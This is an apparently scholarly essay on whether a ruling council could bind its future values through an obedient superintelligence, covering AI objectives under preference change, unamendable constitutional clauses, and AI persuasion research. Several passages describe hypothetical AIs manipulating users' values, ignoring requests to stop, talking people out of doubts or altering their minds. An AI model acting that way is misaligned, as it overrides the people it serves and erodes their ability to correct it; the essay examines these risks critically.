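A binding order tells the AI to maximise the initial reward, which worked well for Bob in the table. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, the same objective makes the AI show him conspiracy content forever. If he somehow returns to his natural state and asks it to stop, the AI will ignore him and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Learning his values afresh every year may not help, because once Bob is locked in, he will keep saying that he wants to stay as he is. The council of zealots' AI would likewise keep its members zealous, even if they later asked it to stop.

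An AI that serves a person's initial values can also push them away from those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, though his AI could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will hate it. An AI that serves Derek's initial values will therefore push him into poetry, and he will then stop holding those values.

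Derek then ends up badly off. The AI keeps encouraging him to write because his initial self wants him to, but he now scores each further step of this life at −10. Carroll and colleagues note that nothing limits how large such a loss could be. Something similar could happen to a council that cared so much about preventing torture that it ordered its members to review every complaint. Years of this work might harden them until they no longer cared about the victims, but the AI would keep sending them complaints to review.

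Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit other versions of Bob's story, including some in which the AI's influence seems welcome, so the mathematics can't be used to distinguish corruption from correction. For instance, the AI might introduce a bigot to neighbours he despises. He hates the first meeting but values the later ones, and before any of them he would be as hard to please as natural Bob. An AI that always sided with the earlier self would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it would also keep the bigot away from his neighbours.

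Another of the eight objectives compared by Carroll and colleagues scores each step by the values the person would have had without the AI. This allows ordinary changes of mind. For a council, however, those include any changes caused by holding power, which are the ones its members fear. It is also hard to say what they would have valued without the AI, since most of their power comes from it.

### Acting only where every self agrees

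Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. The AI may follow a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction by the AI from every state of mind they could reach. In symbols, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ in Θ, where Θ is the set of reachable states of mind, EU_θ is the expected total score judged from state θ, π is the plan and π_noop is inaction. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another.

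This rule allows an AI to change people, as a tutor or a therapist does, if every possible self would welcome the change or at least not mind it. By design, it leaves no self worse off than it would have been without the AI. But any self the AI could produce can veto a plan, and an AI that can influence people in many ways could produce many selves. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because natural Bob rejects any plan that shows him the content. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule will often permit only inaction, and suggest that people may then need to ask whether to build the system at all.

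Alice's case shows that doing nothing does not treat the two selves equally. If inaction means that the assistant orders no food, the rule stops it from ordering her a burger, because the earlier Alice would object. The rule also stops it from cancelling a burger she has ordered herself, because the later Alice would object.

In the council's case, the AI would neither help the members extend their rule nor remove them from office. That could be enough to end their rule if they needed its help to stay. But if the AI already ran the police and the power stations, it would be hard to say what "doing nothing" meant, and an AI that carried on with its work might keep the council in power.

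The rule also leaves out everyone except the commander. A plan to stop the torture of prisoners would fail the rule if the council could become a version of itself that preferred the torture, however many prisoners would benefit.

### Weighing the selves against each other

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would give each self a share in the decision, not a veto. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person's past, present and possible future selves rather like members of a group. He argues that people should multiply how much each self values an outcome by the weight they give that self, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest expected total. Past selves have some claim because their sacrifices benefit later selves. Selves that have more in common with the present one may deserve more weight.

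Suppose, to illustrate this, that Monday's council values leaving office on time at +10 compared with staying. The council at the end of its term values it at −6, and the retired members, looking back, value it at +4. With equal weights the total is 10 − 6 + 4 = 8, so they should leave. If the council at the end of its term counts three times as much as the others, the total is 10 − 18 + 4 = −4, so they should stay.

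Pettigrew doesn't think there is a single correct set of weights, so two councils could both follow his method and disagree. They would also need a common scale for the values they weigh. A council that loved power intensely might value leaving at −60, and the AI would have to decide whether to take that number at face value. The retired members who are glad they left will exist only if the council leaves. If it stays, its members may grow old believing they were right to stay, and the AI would have to count their satisfaction too.

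Having an AI maximize the sum creates another problem, because the AI could raise the total by changing the selves. Giving weight to Monday's council would limit this but not prevent it. If the future selves together had enough weight, the AI could still raise the total by making them easy to please, as Alice's assistant did.

### Three ways the council might change

The right answer also depends on how the council has changed. The table covers the three changes described at the start, in which members came to enjoy the palace, to believe that their successors planned a massacre, or to think that the suffering of enemies did not count. In each case, the whole council has changed in the same way and now asks the AI to cancel the order. None of these writers discussed such an order, so the table's answers extend their views to a new case.

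| View | Enjoys the palace | Believes in the massacre | Discounts enemies' suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Cancel, unless comfort has clouded their judgment | Cancel, unless fear has clouded their judgment | Perhaps enforce, if they have become new selves |
| Korsgaard | Cancel if they endorse the taste on reflection | Cancel if they reached the belief themselves | Cancel if they reasoned their way to it |
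| Dworkin and Dresser | Cancel while they are competent | Cancel while they are competent | Cancel while they are competent |
| Initial reward | Enforce | Enforce | Enforce |
| Real-time or final reward | Cancel, and perhaps encourage the taste | Cancel, and perhaps encourage the belief | Cancel, and perhaps encourage the indifference |
| The cautious rule | Neither help nor interfere | Neither help nor interfere | Neither help nor interfere |
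| Pettigrew | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |

Parfit's view suits the council's needs poorly. The council has the strongest case for binding itself against a new taste for luxury, but such a taste hardly makes anyone a new person. Under his view, the AI would enforce the order most firmly after a deep change of conviction, when it is least clear whether the earlier or the later council is mistaken. Korsgaard's view is more useful because the AI could investigate how a change came about. It could discover, for example, that a flatterer had invented the massacre. But under her view, the AI would also release a council that had reasoned its way to cruelty.

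Initial reward is the only view in the table under which the superintelligence enforces the order every time, and under that view it would also enforce an order from zealots. A council that wants its order enforced therefore needs some reason besides the authority of its earlier self.

It may have one, because its two clauses mainly protect other people. Alice's fast food mostly harms Alice herself, so it makes sense to ask which Alice should decide. A prisoner's claim not to be tortured doesn't depend on which council is deciding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and others, similarly argues that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have agreed on, not simply their users' preferences.

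The Russian could have used this kind of claim too. His promise was between himself and his wife, so the outcome depended on whether he could release her. If he had promised the land to the peasants, only they could have released him under the usual rule about promises. Parfit might reply that the older man was not the one who had promised, but someone holding the deed for the peasants would not need his agreement. The council could likewise have its AI owe the duty to the population, so that neither Monday's members nor Tuesday's could cancel it. The council would then have to ensure that the population's consent was genuine, which would be difficult if people were living under an obedient superintelligence. Kagame's supporters, for example, could point to the referendum that let him stay.

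## Entrenching a few rights or a whole set of values

The content of a binding order matters as much as who may cancel it. A prisoner has a claim not to be tortured whichever council is in charge, but it is much harder to argue that anyone has a claim to live in a society that keeps a particular faith.

Suppose the five decent members order their AI never to permit torture or slavery, and the council of zealots orders its AI to keep society true to their creed. The first order sets a rights floor, a short list of protections that nobody may ever remove, and leaves everything else open. The second could govern marriage, schooling, art and questions nobody has thought of yet.

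The two orders also need different kinds of enforcement. An AI can stop people from torturing prisoners even if they want to, but it can't keep a society true to a creed unless people go on believing it. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects people to be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and probably those of their children. A ruler would not need to watch a population designed to share the ruler's views. The zealots' AI would have strong reason to use this method, and then nobody would be left to notice if the creed was wrong.

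### How unamendable clauses work

Constitution-makers have tried entrenching both a few rights and whole sets of values, in what lawyers call unamendable or eternity clauses. The best known is Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. Parliament can amend most of the Basic Law by a two-thirds vote in each house, but Article 79(3) rules out any amendment that would affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and human rights, and Article 20 covers democracy, the rule of law, the welfare state and federalism. The Federal Constitutional Court could declare such an amendment void.

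The drafters of Germany's Basic Law were thinking of 1933, when the Enabling Act gave Hitler's government a seemingly legal way to abolish the previous constitutional order. They did not expect a clause to stop a future dictator. Thomas Dehler, who later became justice minister, thought it would merely deny a dictatorship its "mask of legality". The drafters also included Article 146, under which the Basic Law lapses once the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

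A superintelligence could stop a dictator, which Dehler thought no clause could do. It would also leave no way to undo the entrenchment unless the council wrote one into its order.

About four in five national constitutions in force at the end of 2015 made some amendments harder than usual or ruled them out, if only during an emergency. Of the 57 in Europe and post-socialist Central Asia, 19 banned some amendments outright. In Europe, such bans have most often protected the republic against a return to monarchy. Others protect democracy, fundamental rights or, as in Romania, the official language, so many clauses combine basic rights with something closer to a creed. A few protect presidential term limits, as Niger's did.

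Roznai (2014) points out that most unamendable clauses do not forbid their own amendment. A parliament can amend the clause first and then change what it protected, and he finds that this works in practice.

After its 1974 revolution, Portugal adopted a constitution that shielded 15 principles from amendment. Some were democratic rules and basic rights. Others committed the country to a planned economy and collective ownership of the main means of production. Portuguese politicians found these economic commitments increasingly restrictive after the country joined the European Communities in 1986. In 1989 they rewrote the unamendable list to allow a mixed economy and kept the basic rights. An AI ordered to defend the original list would have had to stop them.

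### Whether courts have used the clauses well

Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* examined 114 decisions by European supreme and constitutional courts between 1945 and 2016. In 28 of them, the court used an entrenchment clause to strike down an amendment, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe and Turkey after 1990. Hein judged that only about a third of these 28 rulings helped to protect essentials such as democracy or human rights, and that most of the others wrongly restricted democratic self-rule.

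Turkey's constitution, for example, makes secularism unamendable. In 2008, 411 of the 550 members of parliament voted for amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities, but the Constitutional Court annulled the amendments. Supporters of the ruling thought it defended the secular state, while critics thought it kept religious women out of higher education. An AI enforcing the same clause would have had to side with one group or the other.

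Hein's *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* examined 153 decisions and found that courts mostly showed restraint. The factors that best explained when they overreached were how democratic the country was, how political the appointment of judges was, and how fragmented the party system was. Political appointment should worry a council, because it would be choosing and training its own judge.

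These results depend on Hein's own view of what democracy requires. They also can't include bad amendments that nobody proposed because a clause forbade them, so the clauses may do more good than the rulings suggest.

### Mistakes that people tried to make permanent

Some early laws that were meant to last forever protected things that almost everyone now rejects. In 1665 the king of Denmark and Norway declared that his absolute power would last forever. Four years later, the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which the philosopher John Locke helped write, gave free men absolute power over their slaves and declared that the whole document could never be changed.

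The framers of the US Constitution temporarily entrenched the slave trade in 1787. They barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V barred amendments to that restriction until then. Individual states could still ban the trade, and most did. But South Carolina reopened it in 1803, and traders brought in tens of thousands more captives before the deadline. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day the clause allowed.

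In 1861, with southern states already leaving the union, both houses of Congress approved the Corwin Amendment by two-thirds majorities. It would have forbidden any future amendment that let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery inside a state. In his inaugural address a few days later, Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection to making this protection "express and irrevocable". A few states ratified the amendment, but the Civil War ended the effort. In 1865 the states ratified an amendment that abolished slavery.

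Nobody knows whether the Corwin Amendment would have prevented abolition. It did not expressly forbid its own repeal, so Congress and the states might have repealed it first, as Portugal did with its list. An AI that treated the 1861 text as final would have blocked abolition in 1865 and protected slavery in every state that wanted to keep it.

| Clause | What it protected | Intended life | What happened |
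|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark and Norway, 1665 | Absolute monarchy | Forever | Norway abandoned it in 1814 and Denmark by 1849 |
| United States, 1787 | The import of slaves | Until 1808 | It expired, and Congress banned the trade |
| France, 1884 | The republic | Forever | The Vichy regime set the republic aside in 1940, and later constitutions restored the clause |
| Albania, 1925 | The republic | Forever | The president became king in 1928, and a new ban protected the monarchy |
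| Germany, 1949 | Dignity, democracy, federalism | Until a new constitution | Still in force |
| Portugal, 1976 | Basic rights and a planned economy | Forever | Parliament rewrote the economic parts in 1989 |

Coups, changes of regime and legal workarounds ended good clauses as well as bad ones. A superintelligence could prevent all of these.

### The case for a short list

A ban on torture and slavery is much safer to entrench than an absolute monarchy. People who disagree about religion, economics and family life can mostly agree on such a ban. If nobody ever wants to torture or enslave anyone, almost nothing is lost by having it. It also leaves later generations free to change their minds about everything else.

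In *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, Hohnerlein (2024) takes a similar view of constitutions. He argues that individual rights and fair elections help make a majority's laws acceptable even to those who voted against them. An entrenched tradition or economic policy is harder to defend this way. He would put only one idea beyond amendment, that free and equal people govern themselves through law, which he thinks nobody can reasonably dispute. He considers it a mistake to make even federalism permanent.

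ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* cautions that an unamendable clause may block a change even when parliament agrees on it and the public strongly supports it. In *Constitutional Handcuffs*, Albert (2010) rejects absolute entrenchment because it undermines the public participation that he thinks gives constitutions their meaning. He would replace it with a device that expresses a country's deepest commitments but still allows them to be amended.

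Wide agreement can also be misleading. In 1861, two thirds of Congress agreed to protect slavery, but no enslaved person had a vote. A better test is whether the people a rule burdens could accept it. The torture ban does well on this test, because the people it burdens are would-be torturers, who have little ground for complaint.

Entrenching even a short list of rights can still do some harm. In *The Annoying Constitution*, Schauer observes that constitutional limits often block acts that are both morally sound and good policy. If a council thinks torture might one day prevent a massacre, it has to accept that its order against torture would apply then too.

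### Who counts, and what the words mean

Any minimum set of rights has to specify whom it protects. In 1776 Delaware's constitution permanently banned bringing slaves into the state for sale, but slavery stayed legal there until 1865. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished it, made an exception for people convicted of crimes, and southern states went on to lease convicts to mines and plantations. If an AI had enforced the abolitionists' wording forever, it would have preserved that exception.

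The council would face this problem with its own enforcer, an obedient superintelligence that works without pay and cannot leave. If the system turned out to have interests of its own, a ban on slavery might forbid the arrangement that enforces the ban. The council could exclude AI systems from the order, but if that exclusion was wrong, it would have made the same kind of mistake as Delaware, and no later amendment could correct it.

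The words also need interpreting. In 2004 Germany's constitutional court upheld an amendment that let the police bug private homes to investigate serious crimes, though two of the eight judges thought it violated human dignity. Waldron adds in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* that a written list of rights can distract people from what matters. He thinks countries without the American ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment have discussed the death penalty more wisely, because they could talk about the execution of innocent people instead of what counts as unusual.

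Two protections may also conflict if the order forbids the AI and its commanders to permit torture or slavery, not just to commit them. Suppose slavers have hidden a hundred captives, and only one prisoner knows where. Torturing the prisoner might free the captives, while refusing might leave them enslaved. If the order forbids only committing torture or slavery, the AI and its commanders can always comply by doing neither. The council should either say which ban takes priority or word both to cover only acts that it and its AI commit.

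A short order to prevent something can grow as the AI interprets it. MacAskill warns that the world might at first commit only to minimal moral norms, but that these could "inexorably lead to more thoroughgoing lock-in". For example, an AI that had to prevent slavery everywhere would have to decide whether debt bondage, child labour and forced marriage count as slavery, and each decision would become a permanent part of the order.

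In a milder case, Germany's Constitutional Court treats individual rights as an "objective order of values" that needs protection in all areas of law, as Hohnerlein notes. Germans can appoint new judges with a different view, but the people living under the council's order could not replace its AI.

### Protecting only the power to revise

The council could choose a procedural floor instead of a substantive one such as the ban on torture. A procedural floor, such as the council's clause against permanent orders, would leave every moral question open and protect only people's ability to revise their answers.

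Entrenching only procedures for revision seems safer because people could correct nearly any mistake, but it would also let a majority introduce slavery as long as a later majority could abolish it. The slaves would suffer in the meantime, and they could hardly take part in the later vote unless the order protected their right to do so. It would also have to protect free speech and the freedom to organise, since people can't revise much if they may not discuss it. Even a workable minimum of procedure therefore includes some substantive rights.

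Entrenching procedures isn't neutral either. Waldron points out that people disagree about them too, including who may vote, how to pay for campaigns and whether to have proportional representation. A vote among men, for example, can't fairly settle whether women should vote. AI could bring new versions of this dispute. If people learn to copy their minds, a rule of one vote each might give power to whoever makes the most copies.

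Chile shows how far a procedural rule can favour one side. Under the voting system left by the military government, each district elected two members, and one list could win both seats only with twice as many votes as any other. If one list had 60% of the vote and another had 40%, each got one seat. Changing the system required a four-sevenths majority in both chambers, which gave the right a veto. According to Hohnerlein, the left won large majorities of the vote but still had to negotiate many reforms with the right, and the system lasted until 2015.

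He concludes that constitutions should entrench standards of fairness and leave the details of elections to ordinary law. The council could follow this advice by ordering its AI to make sure people who lose a vote have a fair chance of winning a later one. That would avoid fixing a particular voting system forever, but the AI would have to decide what was fair.

Zealots would object to any order that requires everything to stay open, because it contradicts a faith that claims to be final. Such an order is biased against them, but much less than their own order would be against everyone else. Under fair basic procedures they could keep making converts and winning votes, whereas their order would give everyone else no chance.

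### The case for entrenching more

A commander who is sure of his values may think it negligent to protect only the bans on torture and slavery, since a society with both bans could still let a region starve or shut half its people out of education. MacAskill notes that leaving one's values unprotected "might seem morally reckless", because a fascist regime might take over later. Finnveden and colleagues, also writing for Forethought, think some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values and liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

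But anyone can use this argument. MacAskill points out that a fascist would be just as unwilling to risk a future of communism or liberal democracy. The Danish king in 1665 and the zealots could have reasoned the same way.

This doesn't prove that a commander with good values should entrench only a few rights. If he is right, a longer list would protect people whom a short one leaves exposed. But he can offer much of that protection without making it impossible to change. Iceland's constitution, for instance, makes the Lutheran church the state church, but voters can change this in a referendum.

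A commander might also entrench a way of finding answers. For example, Finnveden and colleagues think an AI could preserve the goal of always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. This would cope with new questions better than a fixed creed. But if the group were the five council members, everyone else would still have to live by their values, possibly long after the members had died.

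### Whether a society can bind itself

A commander who entrenches either list might defend it as the whole society binding itself for its own good. Rothwell quotes an American senator who called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". Elster came to doubt that societies bind themselves in this way, and philosophers still dispute whether they do.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent fits with a founding convention that limits what later generations may consent to. His answer, as Kis (2009) explains it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that a crowd can't decide anything until its members have agreed on how to decide. If they could reopen that agreement at every vote, they would never settle anything else. Rules that are hard to change therefore limit later generations but also enable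 them to govern themselves.

Waldron replies that this defends a different kind of rule. Agreeing on a way to vote does not rule out any particular result, whereas Ulysses had himself tied up to prevent one. Kis describes two more of Waldron's objections. The first is that Ulysses was one man, clear-headed before the song and out of his mind during it. When a later majority disagrees with the founders, both sides may be sane and sincere, and nothing marks the founders' opinion as the community's real one. The second is that judges, unlike Ulysses's crew, have to use their own judgment, which is also the objection to the comparison with a drinker who hands over his car keys.

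Waldron's objection depends on the claim that people disagree reasonably about everything that matters in politics, as Estlund explains in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*. If they do, entrenching a contested right imposes one side's reasonable view on the other. Voting for the right at the start doesn't help much, because an undemocratic policy is still undemocratic when people vote to adopt it. González-Ricoy (2013) defends precommitment against this last argument in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*.

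Kis offers a different defence. He argues that people can have good reason to bind themselves, without assuming that they will later go mad, if one procedure is more likely than another to reach the right decision. He also thinks that Waldron's objections would apply equally to elected legislators, whom Waldron accepts, because they too are a small group using their own judgment. Hohnerlein doubts Holmes's claim that procedural rules need special protection. He argues that a parliament can follow its rules even when a simple majority could change them, since politicians know not to reopen them in every debate.

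Rothwell thinks both camps mistakenly assume that people must choose a commitment for it to be real. She argues that people are often committed by things outside their control. If so, a ban on torture could bind a later council that never agreed to it. A creed could bind the council in the same way, so the commander would still need some other reason to prefer the ban.

The council would be wrong to use Waldron's argument against judicial review to reject all limits on itself. Waldron (2006) relies on four assumptions, including that the society has working democratic institutions. Five people with an obedient superintelligence are not a legislature, and their subjects have no vote to defend. His argument is stronger against an order that would still bind the population after power had returned to elected governments.

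An enforcer that never yields makes both philosophers' worries more serious. Holmes defends rules because they help people to govern themselves, but a rule can stop doing so, as Chile's did before the country eventually changed it. Under a permanent order, the AI would keep enforcing such a rule long after it had become an obstacle. Holmes's argument supports making rules hard to change, but not impossible.

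Waldron thinks everything that people dispute in good faith should be "up for grabs". He accepts devices that slow a decision down, but not ones that take it away from the voters. People who lose a vote, or even a constitutional case, can usually keep arguing and may win in the end. They would lose this chance if an AI enforced the winning side's view forever. This is a strong objection to entrenching the zealots' creed, which many sincere people would dispute. It is a much weaker objection to entrenching the ban on torture, at least where a ruler wants to torture prisoners to stay in power, because such a ruler is hardly disagreeing in good faith.

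## Orders to protect a commander from being persuaded

People who lose a vote may win a later one, but only if other voters can still change their minds. The council could try to prevent its own members from doing so with an order such as "Do not let anyone talk us out of this." This order tells the AI to keep the members from changing their minds, whereas the orders discussed so far tell it how to respond after they have.

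Ordering the AI to protect a council from persuasion is tempting because a corrupted council and a wiser one may use the same words to ask for release from an earlier commitment. If nobody can corrupt the members, the AI won't have to tell those requests apart. But it will have to tell manipulators from honest critics, or keep both away from the council.

### How well AI already persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of AI persuasion so far. In them, 76,977 British adults rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. On average, the conversations moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved them by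 an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Of the eight sets of instructions tested, which included storytelling and appeals to people's moral values, the most persuasive told the model to supply facts and evidence. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to supply facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may have been only a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not significantly increase persuasion.

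It is less clear how much an AI gains from knowing its listener. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal details about them. In pairs where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with those details beat the human 64.4% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), found no significant advantage for GPT-4 without the details. But Hackenburg's team found that personal information added less than one point. Neither result is much evidence about an AI that has worked with the same five people for years and knows what each of them is ashamed of.

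More recent trials compared AI with skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations. Some were with world debating champions who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuader | Shift in listeners' views (points) | How much further AI shifted them |
|---|---|---|
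| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A shift that small wouldn't overturn anybody's convictions. These were also single conversations about policy, with paid volunteers, so they don't show that an AI can change what a person fundamentally cares about. But a council would talk to its AI every day, and an influence that fades over months can build up if it is renewed that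 often.

### The council's own AI

The council may be thinking of flatterers and foreign agents when it says "anyone", but the AI that receives the order is a better persuader than anyone else the council will ever meet.

If the order covers the AI too, the members lose their best adviser on the subject they thought most important. If the AI learned that long solitary confinement does lasting damage to prisoners, and that the council's definition of torture is therefore too narrow, it would not be allowed to tell them.

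The opposite reading is worse, because an order meant to protect members from persuasion could expose them to it for life. If the order doesn't limit what the AI may say, its only task is to keep a belief in place, and persuasion may be the easiest way to do that. When a member begins to have doubts, the AI could talk her out of them, much as Alice's assistant soothed her worries about her health. In the 2026 trials, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, and a busy politician would not check them.

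The order therefore needs a separate rule for the AI's own speech. The rule might require the AI to answer questions fully, give the best evidence on both sides, and never try to preserve or change the commander's belief. The AI would still have to decide what to mention first.

### From warnings to altered minds

**Warnings.** The mildest way to carry out the order is to tell the members when somebody may be manipulating them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short notice before a conversation. It explained that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The notice roughly halved how much the conversation changed people's views, without significantly reducing their general trust in AI. Telling people which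 side the model would argue for made no significant further difference.

Warnings during the conversation may work better still. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that highlighted tactics such as flattery, explained how each might affect them, and pointed out the aim it served. Their beliefs moved 78% less in the direction the AI was pushing.

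Warnings do little harm because the members still hear the argument and can ignore the warning. But they may also lead people to discount good arguments. Orchinik and Rand chose topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, so some of the persuasion that their notice prevented may have been sound. Smith and colleagues' AI always had a harmful aim, so their result can't show how the flags would affect people's response to honest advice. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a second AI that privately warned people about the first. The second AI cut successful manipulation by more than half, but people also became somewhat less likely to follow honest advice. It sometimes wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of two job candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation.

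**Counterarguments.** The AI could also prepare council members in advance to resist bad arguments. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes the psychologist William McGuire's 1961 theory that hearing a weakened version of an argument helps people resist the full version later, much as a vaccine helps the body resist a disease. A council might rehearse the excuses rulers give for staying in office, so that it recognises them when its own members start to use them.

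A later review of the research found that this protection extends to arguments the preparation never mentioned. That helps against a manipulator but is dangerous for anyone who starts out wrong. The zealots' AI could give them weak versions of the usual objections to their faith, and they might then resist good objections they had never heard. Some training may instead make people more discerning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model resisted potentially manipulative persuasion but viewed ethical recommendations more favourably.

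The AI could filter out manipulative material before the members see it. This would stop a forged recording that they might half believe even after a warning. But they couldn't judge the filter's decisions, because they would never see what it removed.

A filter that guards a belief would also block corrections to it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that personalised conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in their favourite conspiracy theories by about 21%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. An AI with orders to protect a conspiracy theorist's convictions would have stopped those conversations.

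Filtering evidence also makes people more certain. The encyclopedia article *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher, who measured the charge of the electron using tiny droplets. They set aside droplets that gave implausible readings, which made the result more precise, and Millikan won a Nobel Prize in 1923. Millikan was good at judging which readings to trust, but a council that threw out every awkward report would grow just as confident whether or not its judgment was good.

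**Keeping critics away.** The AI could keep the members from meeting anyone likely to disagree with them, instead of examining each message. This needs less judgment than a filter and blocks persuasion that comes from friendship and trust. But a critic who is wrong about one thing often knows other things the council needs to hear.

**Altering the mind.** The AI could alter a member's brain so that no evidence could change the belief. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that a political extremist might do this to prove loyalty to a party. He also expects that ordinary people might face strong social pressure to make themselves incapable of reconsidering views their community finds abhorrent.

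This blocks a member's own reflection as well as other people's arguments. She could read every criticism of the belief, follow each step, and still not change her mind. It may also be impossible to reverse in practice. A member who learns that a filter has been hiding things from her can ask for its removal, but MacAskill points out that a person might also choose to want to keep the new preference. A member who did so would never ask to have it reversed.

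### Rulers who hear no bad news

History gives some idea of what happens when nobody dares to contradict a ruler. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called one part of the problem the dictator's dilemma. The more power a ruler has to punish disloyalty, the more reason everyone has to pretend to be loyal, and the less he can know about who really supports him.

The same fear keeps other facts from reaching the commander. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao Zedong. Mao dismissed Peng, other officials learned to keep quiet, and the famine got worse.

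An obedient superintelligence could solve part of this problem, because it has no career to protect and could count the grain itself instead of asking frightened officials. It might have more trouble finding out what people think, because they would know who it reported to. But if it were ordered to shield the members from persuasion, the council would lose even the part it could solve, because the only informant with no reason to fear the council would have to withhold information.

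Shielding commanders from persuasion could hold back moral progress as well as leave them ignorant of facts. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents. A dictator doesn't face that pressure, though most past dictators still met some disagreement because they needed generals, ministers and foreign governments. A council whose AI did the generals' and ministers' work could avoid almost all disagreement, and might not notice that it was doing so.

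The council could exempt plain facts from any order that shields its members from persuasion, so that the AI always reported deaths, hunger and prison conditions. This would prevent the worst failures of government, but the members would have to accept that the facts would affect their values.

### The dogmatism paradox

A council that is sure it is right might see no harm in any of these measures. Its reasoning would resemble a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke presented in a 1972 lecture.

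One argument seems to show that anyone who knows something may ignore objections to it, which is plainly absurd. Suppose a council member knows that her designated successor is honest. Any evidence that he is a crook is then misleading, because it points to something false. Nobody should be guided by misleading evidence, so it seems that she may ignore every accusation against him, however well documented. The same reasoning would apply to anything a person knows.

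The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the standard reply in 1973, which is that new evidence can make someone lose knowledge. The member may know today that her successor is honest, but if she sees bank records that seem to show bribes, she will probably no longer know it. She then has no grounds for dismissing the records as misleading.

Biro, in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, adds that people's attitude to evidence depends on what they think they know rather than what they do know. The zealots think they know that their faith is true. Even if it were sound to ignore evidence against real knowledge, they could not tell from their own perspective whether they were entitled to ignore it.

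Harman's reply explains why the member should take the bank records seriously once she has seen them, but not why she shouldn't act beforehand to protect her belief that her successor is honest, while she still knows it is true. She could take a pill that fixed the belief, or avoid anyone who disagreed with her. An order to shield her from persuasion serves the same purpose as the pill. *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2025) tries to close this gap in Harman's reply.

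One answer uses probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is 95% sure he is honest, and that damning records would turn up 60% of the time if he were a crook but only 2% of the time, through some mix-up, if he were honest. If such records turn up, there is about a 61% chance that he is a crook. The pill makes a difference only when they turn up, and in most of those cases it would protect her mistaken belief that he is honest.

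Salow reaches a similar conclusion without relying on probabilities. He argues that people should compare taking the pill with not taking it in the cases where the choice would change the result. In those cases, strong evidence against the belief appears, and the belief may well be false.

Now suppose a rival's AI can forge perfect records, so that they turn up 60% of the time whether the successor is honest or not. Then the records are no evidence of whether he is honest, and he is still 95% likely to be. But she may not be able to tell that they are forged, and may dismiss him anyway. The pill would protect her belief in his honesty, which is probably true. Salow's argument allows for this because it assumes that people will respond rationally to the evidence they get. He accepts that avoiding evidence needn't be dogmatic when they won't.

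The paradox therefore doesn't rule out every shield. A shield is useful when the evidence against a belief would have looked just as convincing if the belief were correct, and the person would fail to discount it. Persuasion by AI often meets the first condition. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the model argued against what participants already believed, or took a random side if they were near the middle. Without a warning, people moved about 8 points towards the model's side, although some of that shift might have happened anyway. If a model can make a convincing case for either side, finding its case convincing is weak evidence that it is right.

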